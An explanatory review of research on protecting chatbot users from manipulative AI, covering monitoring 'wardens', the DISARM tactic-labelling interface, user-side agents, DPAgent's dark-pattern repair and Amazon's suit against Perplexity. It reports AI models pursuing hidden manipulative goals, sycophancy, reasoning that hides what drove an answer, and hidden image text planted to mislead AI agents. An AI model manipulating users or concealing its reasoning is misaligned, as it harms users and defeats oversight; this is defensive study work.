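| 200 | 70 | 69 |
| 400 | 140 | 52 |

If avoiding a bad decision counts as much as losing a good one, the warden breaks even when 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0), or about 20 per cent, of conversations are manipulative. Below that share, it does more harm than good. In the simulations the threshold is about 40 per cent, but the human figure deserves more weight because simulated users are a poor guide to how people behave.

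The two kinds of mistake are often not equally serious. Someone who wrongly refuses a coding assistant access to a folder can grant it a minute later, but someone who gives a dishonest assistant access to all their files cannot undo the exposure. If avoiding a bad decision is worth ten times as much as keeping a good one, the threshold becomes 8.6 / (8.6 + 350), or about 2.4 per cent. With the simulation figures, it is about 6 per cent.

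These thresholds rest on several assumptions:

- Every conversation ends in a decision.
- Manipulative and honest assistants in ordinary use resemble those in the experiment.
- The warden's effects stay the same with repeated use.
- Reading the notes costs the user nothing.

The third assumption matters less than the uncertainty in the original figures. If users came to ignore correct and mistaken warnings equally, both kinds of warning would have less effect, but the threshold would not move. The original figures come from one small experiment, and a modest change in the 8.6 points would shift the thresholds noticeably.

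Nobody knows how common manipulation is in ordinary chatbot use, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured the related potential for conversations to distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or to lead users to hand over personal decisions to the AI. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. The models rated 0.076 per cent of conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. They found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

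If manipulation were equally common across subjects, a warden would be much easier to justify for some than for others. With manipulation in 8 per cent of cases, a warden's benefits would equal its harms if preventing a bad decision mattered about three times as much as losing a good one. At 1 per cent, it would have to matter about 24 times as much, and at 0.076 per cent about 320 times. A warden that ran all the time would therefore probably do more harm than good for most people. One that started only when a user discussed a large investment, or when an assistant asked for unusual access to files, could be worthwhile.

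Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. The AI in the warden experiment instead tried to win people over to a particular worse option. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a warden could help someone who keeps asking a sycophantic chatbot to confirm a delusion, and who may not welcome a note contradicting it.

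Showing only high-risk notes might reduce false alarms, but not by enough. In the simulations, the warden sent more than twice as many of these notes about manipulators as about honest assistants. Even at a ratio of three to one, if 1 per cent of conversations were manipulative, only about 3 per cent of high-risk notes would concern a manipulator. Wachowiak and colleagues consider false alarms the main obstacle to using wardens in practice, and plan to improve the warden's instructions or train models for the job.

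### The warden's own biases

Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be biased against some values or groups of people. In the hiring task, for example, it might flag praise for one candidate but not the same praise for another. If an employer gave a biased warden to every member of its hiring committees, the bias would be repeated across hundreds of decisions. Each member would receive the advice privately, so nobody would see the pattern.

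The swapping test suggested for AI Watchdog would also work here, swapping candidates' names or backgrounds instead of brands. The honest conversations would be especially informative, because a warden that raised more false alarms when women were recommended, for example, would harm women even if it caught every manipulator. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' concern about monitors influencing their users applies strongly to a warden, because it recommends a course of action.

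### Who would run it and read the conversations

The chatbot's provider could run the warden most easily, since it already has the conversations. But if the chatbot's hidden goal were to sell the provider's own products, the provider would be paying for a warden that advised customers not to buy them. The provider could also make the warden less sensitive to sales tactics, and users would have no way of knowing.

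An independent company would not have that conflict of interest, but one more party would read the conversations. Running the warden on the user's own device would avoid both problems, and the results for weak wardens make this more realistic. In a comparison of wardens from different developers, two of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B, best balanced stopping manipulators with leaving honest assistants alone. Anyone can download Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. With each parameter compressed to four bits, the model would take up about 2 gigabytes, compared with 35 for the model AI Watchdog uses, so it could fit on many laptops and recent phones.

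Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden locally to protect privacy and give users more control over it. But they accessed all their models through an online service, so the study doesn't show how quickly a phone could produce the advice or how much battery it would use. Speed matters because advice that arrives after the user has granted access to their files is too late. The favourable result for Gemma also comes from simulated users, who followed advice more closely than people do.

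## Showing users the tactics a model is using, tested with DISARM

A warden reads only the conversation, so it has to guess the other AI's goals. In October 2026 Smith and colleagues tested DISARM, an interface that uses a manipulative AI's own plan to label its tactics and hidden goals during the conversation. People who saw the labels were much harder to influence, but outside an experiment only a provider would have access to such a plan.

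### What the user sees

DISARM looks like an ordinary chat window for the first three replies. The user then has to read a notice that warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply. After a short tutorial, the user can ignore anything DISARM shows.

DISARM puts a small tag under a reply to mark it as containing emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Suppose someone asks whether to start investing, and the AI answers that few people know about a certain high-risk fund and the chance won't last. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the claim that the chance won't last, labels the tactic as scarcity, explains how it may affect the reader, and names the hidden goal it may serve. A separate summary of the whole conversation, modelled on a nutrition label, gives the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the hidden goals, and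 describes how a healthier assistant would have behaved.

Twelve people had tried an earlier version with a permanent side panel. They rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, but they liked tags attached to the text they were reading. Most preferred one interruption to repeated warnings.

### The study behind the manipulative AI

Smith and colleagues adapted their AI from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user dependent on it; in others it had a beneficial hidden goal or none. Before each manipulative reply, the software offered the model three tactics from a list of 17, including guilt, flattery and appeals to authority, and the model recorded which one it chose, if any. A harmful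 hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief.

Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations using earlier methods of detecting manipulation, and almost none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Google DeepMind likewise found that counting tactics doesn't reliably predict influence. This is a problem for DISARM's summary, which displays an "influence level" that users could mistake for a measure of how far the AI has changed their minds.

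### How far people's beliefs moved

In the DISARM experiment, 488 Americans rated eight statements from 0 to 100, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", and chose a topic from those where their belief and confidence were lowest. Each then sent seven to ten messages to an AI with a harmful hidden goal related to that topic. DISARM labelled the replies for 238 people, and the other 250 had an ordinary chat window.

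People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the AI's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference is between about 8 and 16 points. The benefit did not vary significantly between topics.

The AI may not have caused all of the rise in both groups' ratings. The software selected topics that people had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same topics again. If this effect accounted for three points in each group, the AI raised the control group's ratings by about 12 points and the DISARM group's by almost nothing. A comparison group with a neutral AI would have shown how large the effect was.

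Other features of the experiment may have made DISARM look more effective than it is. The researchers instructed the AI to back off when a user resisted, which a determined manipulator would not do. People who had just read that the chatbot could be manipulative may also have guessed that they were supposed to resist it. And some of the statements, such as "AI can help with decision making", are reasonable, so refusing to change one's view was not always the better judgement.

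DISARM had a smaller effect on what people planned to do than on how they rated the AI. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they planned to act on at least some of the advice averaged 4.24 without DISARM and 3.23 with it. This difference is about half a standard deviation, compared with more than 0.8 for ratings of the AI's ethics and good intentions. As with AI Watchdog, recognising manipulation did not necessarily mean resisting it.

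At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal. The control group's intention to act fell only to 3.63, still higher than the DISARM group's had been before the explanation. A warning during the conversation may help more than a full explanation afterwards, although the researchers did not test this.

### How people pushed back

Smith and colleagues sorted the DISARM group's 1,927 messages into 16 kinds of response, which they combined into five broader types. The last column shows how strongly each type was associated with movement towards the AI's goal.

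| Type of response | Example | Share of messages | Correlation with movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | Thanking the AI and carrying on | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| Arguing with the content | Asking for citations | 28.4% | -0.13 |
| Redirecting the AI | Asking for other options | 24.0% | -0.13 |
| Expressing a feeling | Voicing disbelief | 7.0% | -0.22 |
| Confronting its motives | Asking whether it is being manipulative | 4.6% | -0.08 (not significant) |

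The 40.5 per cent may overstate how many people ignored the warning, because it apparently includes messages sent before the warning appeared. Conversations averaged about eight user messages, three of them before the warning. The researchers also counted a curt refusal as no resistance if the user gave no reason. They did not sort the control group's messages, so we can't tell from the figures whether DISARM made people push back more.

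People disputed the advice about six times as often as they questioned the AI's motives, and only about 1 per cent of messages asked for sources or proof. Those who objected more were persuaded less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start. Smith and colleagues suggest that an interface could help users ask for evidence or another point of view. This seems worth testing, since asking for a comparison table removed models' preference for sponsored products in the advertising experiments.

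### Why the labels came from the AI's plan

Before writing each reply, the AI had to consider the user's latest message and choose at most one tactic and one hidden goal. DISARM showed the user those choices, so the researchers could test the effect of disclosure without also testing the accuracy of a detector.

The researchers had tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A language model's labels barely agreed with the researchers' (0.010 to 0.106), so the team abandoned the attempt.

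Other teams have had similar difficulty. In Shen and colleagues' study, two annotators chose the same tactic for 55 per cent of 98 replies. In *CLAIM* (2025), annotators naming manipulative techniques in courtroom dialogues reached 0.41 on an agreement measure similar to kappa. *CogManip* (2026) compared an AI judge's manipulation scores with people's scores for 1,680 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.459. This leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained, although the paper treats it as support for the judge.

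Plainer categories are easier to label. For *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), two researchers and a language model labelled users' states and companion chatbots' actions, such as validating or correcting the user. The model's kappa with the two researchers was 0.59 and 0.70. Shen and colleagues' annotators also agreed much more on whether the AI was pursuing a hidden goal (0.80) than on which tactic it was using (0.47). However, they rated only 17 conversations for the goal, and looking for a goal the researchers had assigned is probably easier than discovering an unknown one. Even so, detecting where a whole conversation is leading might work better than naming the tactic in each reply.

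The goal also matters because honest advisers use many of the 17 tactics, so a tool that identifies only the tactic can't distinguish a doctor's advice from a sales pitch that uses the same tactics. A doctor who cites leading researchers is appealing to authority, and one who describes life after giving up smoking is appealing to hope.

Protecting users may still not require knowing the AI's plan. Wardens roughly halved manipulators' success while seeing only the conversation. The DISARM experiment had no group that saw only the compulsory notice, so the notice might have produced most of the benefit. Researchers could compare the notice alone, the notice with random tags, and the notice with tags from the AI's plan. If all three worked equally well, users would lose little when a provider withheld the plan.

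### Whether a provider could be required to disclose

The best evidence of a hidden goal may lie in the system prompt or in the model's written reasoning. A shop that rents a model from the lab that trained it normally writes the system prompt itself, so both the shop and the lab have something to disclose. Either could attach a warning signal to each reply, and a tool on the user's device could display it without sending the conversation to anyone else.

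A company that profits from steering its users has an obvious reason not to send that signal. Companies also have more respectable reasons for secrecy. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) mentions security and intellectual property. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who use its open models not to show users the raw reasoning, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. A hidden sales goal would probably appear in those same instructions.

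A disclosure law could most easily cover written instructions, such as system prompts. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most providers of general-purpose models keep their system prompts confidential, but some companies publish them, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in specific contexts. *AISPA* (2026) proposes a method for auditing system prompts that traces problems to particular passages.

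A confidential audit of providers' prompts would protect trade secrets better than publishing them. But providers can change their prompts at short notice, so an auditor would need continuing access. The audit would also miss behavior learned in training, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

A duty to disclose the model's plan would be easier to evade. The AI in the experiment wrote down its tactics because the researchers told it to, and a company could leave out that instruction. If a provider does see a manipulative plan, stopping the reply is better than warning the user, and Smith and colleagues suggest using the plan this way. Disclosure would therefore be most valuable when a provider knows about the manipulation and chooses to allow it, and then an outsider would have to check that the disclosure was complete.

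### Whether the plan can be trusted

Even complete disclosure would help only if the disclosed plan matched what the model did. The AI in the experiment was instructed to name its tactic, and none of the 12 people in the early interviews rejected a tag outright. This is limited evidence that the tags were accurate, because those people could not see inside the model.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal all the tactics it is using. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models often used a hint from the prompt to answer a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model might need to plan a complicated fraud in writing, but probably not a compliment. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key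 factors, and that this varies sharply between model families.

Models are unreliable even about simpler facts, such as whether they are AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that AI systems failed to disclose this in common uses and that instructions could easily suppress the disclosure. A plan that mentions manipulation is therefore good evidence of it, but the absence of any mention is weak evidence that the model is honest.

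### False alarms, lost trust and false reassurance

Every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the notice was always justified and the experiment could not measure false alarms. DISARM might turn people away from good advice, as the warden did, so it needs testing with honest assistants too.

Participants' trust in AI assistants in general also fell. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with acting on an assistant's advice without checking it fell from 3.29 to 2.99 in the control group and from 3.47 to 3.07 with DISARM. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind hardly changed in the control group, but fell from 4.61 to 4.18 with DISARM. The researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone before collecting the second set of ratings, which probably caused some of the decline.

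More checking may be healthy. However, these people were judging all assistants after talking to one that researchers had designed to manipulate them. If they now dismiss sound advice from other assistants, the experience has harmed them in a way that the 78 per cent figure does not measure.

Smith and colleagues also worry about the opposite reaction, in which users feel safe because DISARM is pointing out the manipulation, and so keep talking to an AI they ought to leave. They call this a "protective honeypot". Their experiment could not test it, because participants had to send at least seven messages. They recommend that future tools offer clear ways out, such as switching to another AI or a human source, and that future studies record whether people take them.

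How much this matters depends on the harm. A user being steered towards a slightly more expensive hotel can reasonably stay and read the tags, but someone whose companion chatbot discourages contact with family may need help to leave. Smith and colleagues add that the AI should drop its hidden goal when the user objects, so that people don't have to keep defending themselves against it. DISARM can't make an AI do this by labelling its replies, so the provider would have to build it into the service.

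## AI agents that represent the user

A user who sees DISARM's labels still has to deal with the manipulative AI. Some researchers would rather leave that to an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out tasks online with little supervision. The user tells the agent what they want, and it deals with the shop or website for them. Someone with a damp flat could ask for a dehumidifier under £200 and never read a sales pitch. How well this protects the user depends on whom the agent works for.

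### Representatives and go-betweens

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. Since a go-between can be honest, they also ask whose interests it serves and how much it controls what the two sides can do. In their view, the big online platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and write the rules. For example, eBay prohibits users from using its site to share contact details, which would let them trade elsewhere.

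Kapoor and colleagues expect companies like these to own the first successful agents. Platforms already have users and data on how people carry out tasks online. They have spent billions on AI and want a return, and they need to keep rivals' agents from taking their customers. Newer companies such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves.

If asked to buy a dehumidifier, a platform's agent could favour the platform's own brand, or a seller that buys advertising. Shoppers can look around themselves now, but they would do so less if an agent did all their browsing. The agent would also collect information about many parts of the user's life. Targeted advertising sways a few people in a huge audience but usually has little effect on any one of them. An agent with as much information about its user as a close friend has could tailor its influence to that person. Users who switched agents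 would have to start again with one that had no information about them.

The paper bases this forecast on incentives and reports no experiment. But OpenAI has since added advertising to ChatGPT, and most models in the flight-booking study recommended a sponsor's ticket when the company's instructions encouraged it.

Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative, the "agent advocate", which represents the user and has no obligations to a platform. It would run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could browse a social network and bring back the posts without exposing the user to its tracking and advertisements.

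### Three reforms

Agent advocates need capable models that no platform controls. A small company could rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might change its strategy. Models with openly available weights are safer, although Kapoor and colleagues expect that Meta's and Google's licences would forbid agents that draw revenue away from the two companies' platforms. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to fund public models. They also want funding for affordable computing power, because they doubt that personal devices will be able to run a good agent soon. *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) recommends trying Apertus, Switzerland's public model.

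The second reform is open standards. Agents would carry credentials that list what they can do and link them to a responsible person or company, probably without revealing who it is. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Independent clearinghouses, similar to the systems that process card payments, would check transactions for fraud and collusion. These checks matter because sellers will have agents too, and a seller's agent may try to manipulate the buyer's agent.

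Kapoor and colleagues also want regulators to stop platforms from shutting out agents. A regulator could forbid a platform to block agents from the pages its human customers use, or require it to provide a separate connection for authorised agents. They also argue that users should be able to take their data to another provider. Sanders and Schneier make the same argument about the personal "context" that AI assistants collect, since people who can't move it are stuck with the assistant that has it.

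The paper concedes two serious objections. Nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and the companies that build agent advocates would face the same temptations as platforms. A company might start by serving its users and later sell its recommendations. As with chatbot advertising, it would lose users to competitors only if they noticed.

The computational social scientist Alex Pentland also wants people to have AI defenders, and the data cooperatives he earlier wrote about with Thomas Hardjono could run them. A data cooperative belongs to its members, like a credit union, and manages their data under a duty to act in their interests. Kapoor and colleagues instead rely mainly on open models and competition between small companies. A cooperative would have no outside shareholders pressing it to sell its members' attention, but it would hold many people's data in one place. Running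 an agent on each user's own device would avoid that.

### How DPAgent repairs web pages

DPAgent, a research prototype from June 2026, does part of an advocate's job by looking for dark patterns on websites and changing the page before the user sees it. Shi, Sun and colleagues designed it for seven patterns that lead people to give up personal data, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, tiny close buttons and advertisements disguised as ordinary content (*What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, 2026).

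DPAgent sits between the user and the web, so that pages pass through it on their way to the screen. It works in four steps:

1. A filter tries to reject material that someone has generated or altered to mislead AI systems.
2. A language model writes a list of realistic tasks for the site, and a browsing agent carries them out. Many dark patterns appear only when someone registers or changes a setting.
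3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares screenshots with definitions and examples that five experts checked.
4. A repair agent chooses from five permitted actions: showing a warning, highlighting an important link, blocking content, setting cookies to the user's stated preference, or cleaning up a design that pushes one option.

Shi and colleagues limited the repairs to these five because unrestricted editing could break the page. Some manipulative designs are lawful parts of a website, and DPAgent may only draw attention to those.

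DPAgent was tested on 418 pages from 40 websites, in which experts had identified 282 dark patterns. It detected 243 of them and repaired 218, or 77 per cent of the total. Unlabelled advertisements were the hardest to repair, because the system often could not find them in the page's code. DPAgent scored 0.82 on a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier tool.

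The published figures also imply that DPAgent wrongly found a dark pattern on about 43 of the 233 harmless pages, or 18 per cent. This casts doubt on its most striking result, that 98 per cent of 485 popular websites had at least one dark pattern. Shi and colleagues ran it on an average of nearly eleven pages per site. At that error rate, if the errors are independent, a site with eleven harmless pages has about a nine in ten chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers checked 17 of the flagged homepages and confirmed 16, so the error rate may be lower in practice, but the sample is small.

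The repair rate on these websites also depends on which homepages are counted. DPAgent failed to repair 47 homepages, which the researchers report as 9.7 per cent of all 485 sites. But it had detected dark patterns on only 167 homepages, so it failed on 28 per cent of the homepages where it found them.

Forty people rated the repairs on eight examples, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and 4.2 for the effect on their browsing. The study did not measure whether the repairs reduced participants' disclosure of personal data, the harm DPAgent is meant to prevent.

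### Whether websites can mislead an agent

An agent reads things on a page that its user can't see. Shi and colleagues give the example of a cookie banner that looks normal to a person but has a sentence hidden in the image's transparency data, claiming that all cookies are strictly necessary. A model may take in this false claim.

The researchers altered small areas of real pages that contained dark patterns and measured how often their AI detector still identified the pattern. The defences were the filter and a prompt that warned the detector about such alterations.

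| Alteration | Detected without defences | Detected with both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52% | 66% |
| Changed pixels | 53% | 64% |
| Text in the background colour | 47% | 63% |
| Text in the image's transparency data | 21% | 41% |
| Text distorted so that only software can read it | 48% | 57% |

Even with both defences, the detector missed at least a third of the patterns. Random noise did about as much damage as most of the hidden text, so part of the problem may be that the model couldn't read the image properly, rather than that a false claim misled it.

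The detector was also looking for manipulation, whereas a shopping agent is trying to complete an order. That could make the agent easier to mislead. But software that reads the page's code can find a faint "reject" link as easily as a bright "accept" button. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that people and models are vulnerable to different manipulations, so a fair test of an agent would include tricks designed for each.

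### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A loyal agent is of little use if websites can block it. The main American case on this concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Its optional Assistant can shop for the user. On Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next.

Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Comet did not send Amazon the identifying text that would have revealed an AI agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon says the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping and that Perplexity later disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued Perplexity in November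 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

The dispute was over who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. Amazon argued that Perplexity does, because its servers direct an agent that acts autonomously, unlike an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the user's browser connects to Amazon's servers and Perplexity's own servers never do. It said the Assistant only helps, much as Apple's Safari fills in an address at the checkout.

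Each company also claimed to be protecting shoppers. Amazon submitted evidence that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

The district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and barred the Assistant from the store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that access needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what the customer had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused that order and overturned it on 4 August.

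Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the law punishes a person who gains entry to a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, so the person who enters Amazon's store is the user. Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity, and thought an injunction would impair consumer choice. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

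This victory was narrow because the court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon then turned to contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Its amended complaint in September also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge dismissed part of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

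Amazon has also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta maintains that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, so people see products that aren't based on their shopping history, though some shoppers would consider that an advantage.

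Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, and Kapoor and colleagues want agents to carry credentials for much the same reason. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore serve users only if platforms were also required to admit them.

### The earlier case of Zuckerman v. Meta

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a court in May 2024 to settle a similar question. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would let Facebook users empty their news feed by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. The developer of an earlier tool of this kind had withdrawn it after Meta threatened legal action.

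Zuckerman relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which is best known for shielding platforms from liability for what their users post. Another part of the section protects people who supply tools for filtering out objectionable material. He also wanted the court to declare that his extension would not break the hacking laws that Amazon later used against Perplexity.

In November 2024 the judge dismissed the case without deciding any of this, because Zuckerman had not yet built the extension. He could sue again later. Anyone making such a tool may therefore have to build it, and risk a lawsuit, before a court will tell them whether it is legal.

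Toolmakers can rely more on the Perplexity ruling, because it concerns a product people were already using. The ruling weakens one legal claim against agents used on platforms that object to them, at least in the western states and on similar facts, but it doesn't create a right to use an agent on those platforms.

### What the user gives up

An agent spares its user the countdown timers, flattery and guilt trips that a website might use to make a sale. It also makes some of the judgements the user would have made. If a user asks for a dehumidifier under £200 without saying how noisy it may be or how long it should last, the agent has to guess. The user can check those guesses if the agent presents three machines with the reasons for and against each. If the agent buys one without asking, the user may avoid the seller's influence but accept the agent's choice without examining it. Users could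 keep much of the benefit by letting the agent compare products and making the final decision themselves, especially when a purchase is expensive or hard to reverse.

To shop well, an agent also needs a lot of information about its user, such as their budget, address, tastes and past purchases. The district court in the Perplexity case found strong evidence that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. DPAgent has a similar weakness because it sends screenshots of the pages it checks to commercial models. An agent running on the user's device would avoid this, but Kapoor and colleagues themselves don't expect that to be practical soon.

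The agent's maker may have its own interests too. Muse could keep a shopper away from Amazon's advertisements, but it belongs to a company that makes most of its money from advertising, so Kapoor and colleagues would class it as a platform agent. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant as the user's tool, which settles who enters the store but not whose interests the Assistant serves there. If the maker cooperated, an auditor could apply the swapping test suggested for AI Watchdog by changing which sellers have a deal with the maker. A credential for agents would mean more if it depended on passing such a test. A legal duty of loyalty could let a cheated user claim compensation, but someone would first have to discover the disloyalty.

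## Arguments about who should carry the duty

A legal duty of loyalty would make companies responsible for how their agents and chatbots treat users. Some critics would rather change how those companies make money, and others would leave users to protect themselves. Experiments can show which defences work, but deciding who has a duty to provide them also requires moral and economic arguments.

### Preventing harm at the least cost

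Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and avoiding them. Posner (2005) explains in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that this means finding the "cheapest cost avoider" and making that party legally responsible. Victims can take precautions too, so Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, count the prevention costs of both sides.

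The argument applies to AI only if the provider can prevent manipulation with less expense and effort than anyone else. This is plausible for habits a model learns in training. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update for everyone at once, while each user would have had to learn to discount the praise. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify AI developers as the least-cost avoiders, which suggests giving them more liability. But that paper is about catastrophes, and the party best able to prevent manipulation may depend on where the manipulation comes from.

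The table shows why, using invented figures in which a flattering chatbot and a group of scammers each do £3 million of harm a year. Each total is the cost of a defence plus the harm it fails to prevent.

| Defence | Cost of the defence | Total for the flattering chatbot | Total for the scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £3.0m | £3.0m |
| The provider retrains its model | £0.5m | £1.1m | £3.2m |
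| Users learn to spot the tactics | £2.0m | £3.5m | £3.5m |
| Phones run a detector | £0.8m | £2.6m | £2.6m |

Retraining prevents 80 per cent of the harm from flattery but only 10 per cent of the harm from scammers, because they switch to another model. Retraining to stop scammers costs more than it saves.

The best objection to making the provider responsible is that it can't stop outsiders such as scammers and doesn't know each user's interests. Product liability law partly answers the first point. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a manufacturer's duty of care already includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and AI companies can foresee scams. A provider could therefore owe the public reasonable safeguards on its own service. But those safeguards won't stop a criminal who runs his own copy of a model, so a bank or phone maker may be able to protect users from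 him at the lowest cost.

The provider's lack of knowledge about its users is a problem only for some kinds of harm. The provider can stop its chatbot from making up laboratory tests without knowing anything about a customer. But to know that advice about counting calories is dangerous for a particular user, it would have to collect medical information, and that loss of privacy should be considered too. Users could instead give such details to software on their own devices.

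Posner criticises Calabresi for condemning negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. The least-cost argument about AI has a similar weakness, because nobody has measured what it would cost each possible defender to prevent manipulation. Posner also cites evidence that compensation for workplace injuries may have made workers less careful. Users might likewise check a chatbot's advice less if they knew they could sue over it. However, people notice so little manipulation now that being able to sue may not make them much less careful.

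"The provider" can also mean two companies. If a shop instructs a rented model to push a sponsor's product, the shop wrote the instruction and the AI laboratory trained the model that obeyed it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that holds developers and deployers responsible according to their relative fault, though only in discrimination cases. A similar rule for manipulation would give each company a reason to prevent the part of the manipulation it controls.

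### When the guard profits from the influence

A company that earns more when its chatbot steers people has a reason to protect them badly. Users rarely notice the steering, so they won't punish the company by leaving. They therefore shouldn't have to rely on the company alone for protection. Kapoor and colleagues apply this reasoning to online platforms, and Owens and Law apply it to shopping agents. The company should still protect its users, but someone else should check whether it does.

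The main reply is that the law can change what is profitable. Posner cites research finding that liability for negligence reduced accidents, partly by affecting insurance premiums. An insurer that had to pay for a chatbot's misconduct might likewise charge a careless provider higher premiums.

Manipulation is often harder to notice than a car crash, so liability works much better when somebody independent is looking for it. Suppose that manipulating users earns a company £10 million a year and that the company has a one in twenty chance of having to pay for it. The payment would have to exceed £200 million to make the manipulation unprofitable on average. If outside audits raised the chance to one in two, any payment above £20 million would be enough.

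### Information fiduciaries

Another way to change the incentive is to make the company a fiduciary, which the law requires to act loyally and carefully for the people who trust it. Doctors, lawyers and accountants are fiduciaries. They learn sensitive things about their clients and may not use that information against them.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extended this idea to online services in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). He argues that many of these services also require people to trust a company with sensitive information, so the law could forbid the company to use that information against them, even if it never promised not to. The duties would depend on the service and how much trust and dependence it creates, not on the company's size. On this reasoning, a small firm whose users confide in its companion chatbot every night could owe them more than a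 large firm whose chatbot answers questions about the weather.

Balkin also hoped to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. A lawyer generally has no free-speech right to use a client's secrets for personal gain, and a company with similar duties would generally have no right to use its users' secrets that way either. This argument could help a legislature answer the objection that rules against manipulation restrict speech.

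However, Balkin's proposal is mainly about personal data, and a chatbot can flatter every user the same way without using any. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) fits manipulation better because it would also prohibit companies from designing digital tools that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Owens and Law start from the law on human agents. An estate agent can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest, and a shop's AI assistant may face the same conflict between the shop and its customers.

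Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School wrote the best-known critique, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They set out their main objections, with Facebook as the example, in their introduction to a *Symposium* on the essay:

- Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who often gain from what harms users. Putting users first would mean giving up advertising based on their behaviour, which Balkin does not demand.
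- A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to connect them with friends.
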